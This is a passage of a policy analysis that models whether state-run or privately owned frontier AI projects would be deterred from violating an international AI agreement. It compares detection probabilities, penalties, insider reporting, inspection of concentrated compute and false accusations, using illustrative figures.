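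How much deterrence rests on private ownership also depends on how it is measured. State direction removed 69 percent of the expected cost, but at a gain of 100 units it removed all of the deterrence, since the violator went from complying to cheating. It would have changed nothing at a gain below 74.4, because the remaining foreign penalties would have been enough to deter cheating, or at a gain above 237, because a private company would have cheated too. If the gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 units, state direction changes the outcome in 54 percent of cases. If the range extends to 600, the figure is 27 percent. None of these figures separates the effect of ownership from that of the government's willingness to enforce the law.

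### Changing the assumptions

Because the numbers are invented, the result is useful only to the extent that it holds when they change. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the state project.

| Case | Detection | Penalty | Expected cost | Gain | Does the violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project, as above | 0.496 | 150 | 74.4 | 100 | Yes |
| Compelled company, courts punish half the time | 0.496 | 225 | 111.6 | 100 | No |
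| Larger gain to the state | 0.496 | 150 | 74.4 | 200 | Yes |
| One concealment effort defeats all channels | 0.3 | 150 | 45 | 100 | Yes |
| Project that is easier to inspect | 0.748 | 150 | 112.2 | 100 | No |
| Violator loses its gain when caught | 0.496 | 250 | 124 | 100 | No |

Independent courts, easier inspection and loss of the gain each reverse the result. The other two changes make deterrence harder.

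Suppose the government compels a private company to do the work, and detection is as poor as for a state project, but judges and prosecutors outside the government's control can still impose the domestic penalties. If they do so with probability q, the total penalty is 150 + 150q, which exceeds the 202 needed for deterrence once q is above about 0.34. A credible promise of a pardon would bring q back to zero. The calculation also treats the government and the company as a single decision maker, but the government receives most of the gain while the company's managers face prison. The domestic penalties therefore deter only if the managers fear them more than they fear disobeying the order.

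A government may value a frontier model more than a company does, because it expects military power as well as money. If its gain is 200 units, foreign penalties would have to exceed 403 to deter it. Better detection could not make up the difference, since the state would lose only 150 even if detection were certain. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), a model of nuclear test monitoring, separates parties that would comply anyway, those that verification can deter, and those that no available verification system can deter. With penalties of 150, any state that values the violation at more than 150 belongs to the last group. More inspectors would not deter such a state, though they might still give other countries a useful warning.

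The calculation assumed that the channels are independent, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise describes its six verification approaches as "largely independent". But three of the six (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) rely at least partly on people who know about the work. The paper acknowledges that a violator could use a small group of carefully vetted staff and keep them under surveillance. This would weaken all three approaches.

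If the channels overlap completely, insiders and inspectors find only runs that foreign intelligence would have found anyway. The detection probability then equals that of the best single channel, 0.3, and foreign penalties would have to exceed 333 to deter the state. If no two channels ever find the same run, the probabilities add up to 0.6, and the expected penalty is 90, still less than the gain. The independence assumption therefore affects how badly deterrence fails but not whether it fails. By the same reasoning, the company's detection probability can't fall below 0.5, so its expected penalty is at least 150 and it would comply in every case.

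Supporters of state control argue that a single large project would be easier to watch than several companies. If so, inspectors might find a violation with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the state would comply. It would comply at any probability above about 0.47, which is slightly less than the inspectors' chance of catching the private company.

Some evidence suggests that concentrating chips at fewer sites makes them easier to find. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many random inspections it would take to find undeclared AI chips hidden behind the electricity meters of larger American businesses. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years would take about 2,650 inspections a year if the violator used 131 sites with 16 chips each. It would take only 329 a year if the violator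 used one site with 2,048 chips, because fewer than a thousand places use enough electricity to hide a site that large. Raising the chance to 99 percent would take roughly 1.4 times as many inspections.

These estimates assume that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit the right place and that the grid and meter data are reliable. A government hiding its own project could falsify the data or refuse the visits. Concentration therefore makes a state project easier to inspect mainly when the state cooperates, and the 0.2 chance that inspectors find the project may be too high if it is covert. If they had no chance, the overall probability of detection would fall to 0.37 and the expected cost to 55.5.

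**Losing the gain.** So far, a violator that gets caught has kept its 100 units. Parshall uses a condition in which it loses them, so that cheating pays only when

p × penalty < (1 − p) × gain

which is the same as p < gain / (gain + penalty). For the state project the threshold is 100 / 250, or 0.4. Actual detection is 0.496, so the state complies, although neither detection nor the foreign penalties have changed. The reversal holds only for gains below about 148 units.

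In Weissenberger's model, a violator can keep some of the value of a violation after it is caught. In the example, the state complies if detection takes away at least 52 percent of the gain. With AI, the share lost would depend heavily on timing. Inspectors who stop a training run halfway may deny the violator nearly all of the gain, but if the model is already finished, they can't be sure they have found every copy. Detecting violations sooner could therefore strengthen deterrence as much as making detection more likely.

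### False accusations and partial remedies

A state that complies may also be punished by mistake, which makes compliance less attractive. Weissenberger's model includes this risk because more sensitive monitoring catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a complying state has a 10 percent chance of suffering the full penalty. Cheating then adds only 0.496 − 0.1 = 0.396 to the risk of punishment, and foreign penalties would have to exceed about 253 instead of 202 to deter cheating. Treaty members that punish on weak evidence can therefore reduce deterrence even if they catch more violators.

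Remedies can be combined, so none has to restore deterrence alone. Protecting insiders so well that they report a state project as often as a corporate one would raise the probability of detection to 0.664 and the expected cost of a violation to 99.6, which practically equals the gain. A more modest program that raised the probability that insiders report the project from 0.1 to 0.25 would bring the expected cost to only 87, and raising foreign penalties from 150 to 175 would also bring it to about 87. Together, these two measures would bring it to 101.5, just enough to exceed the gain.
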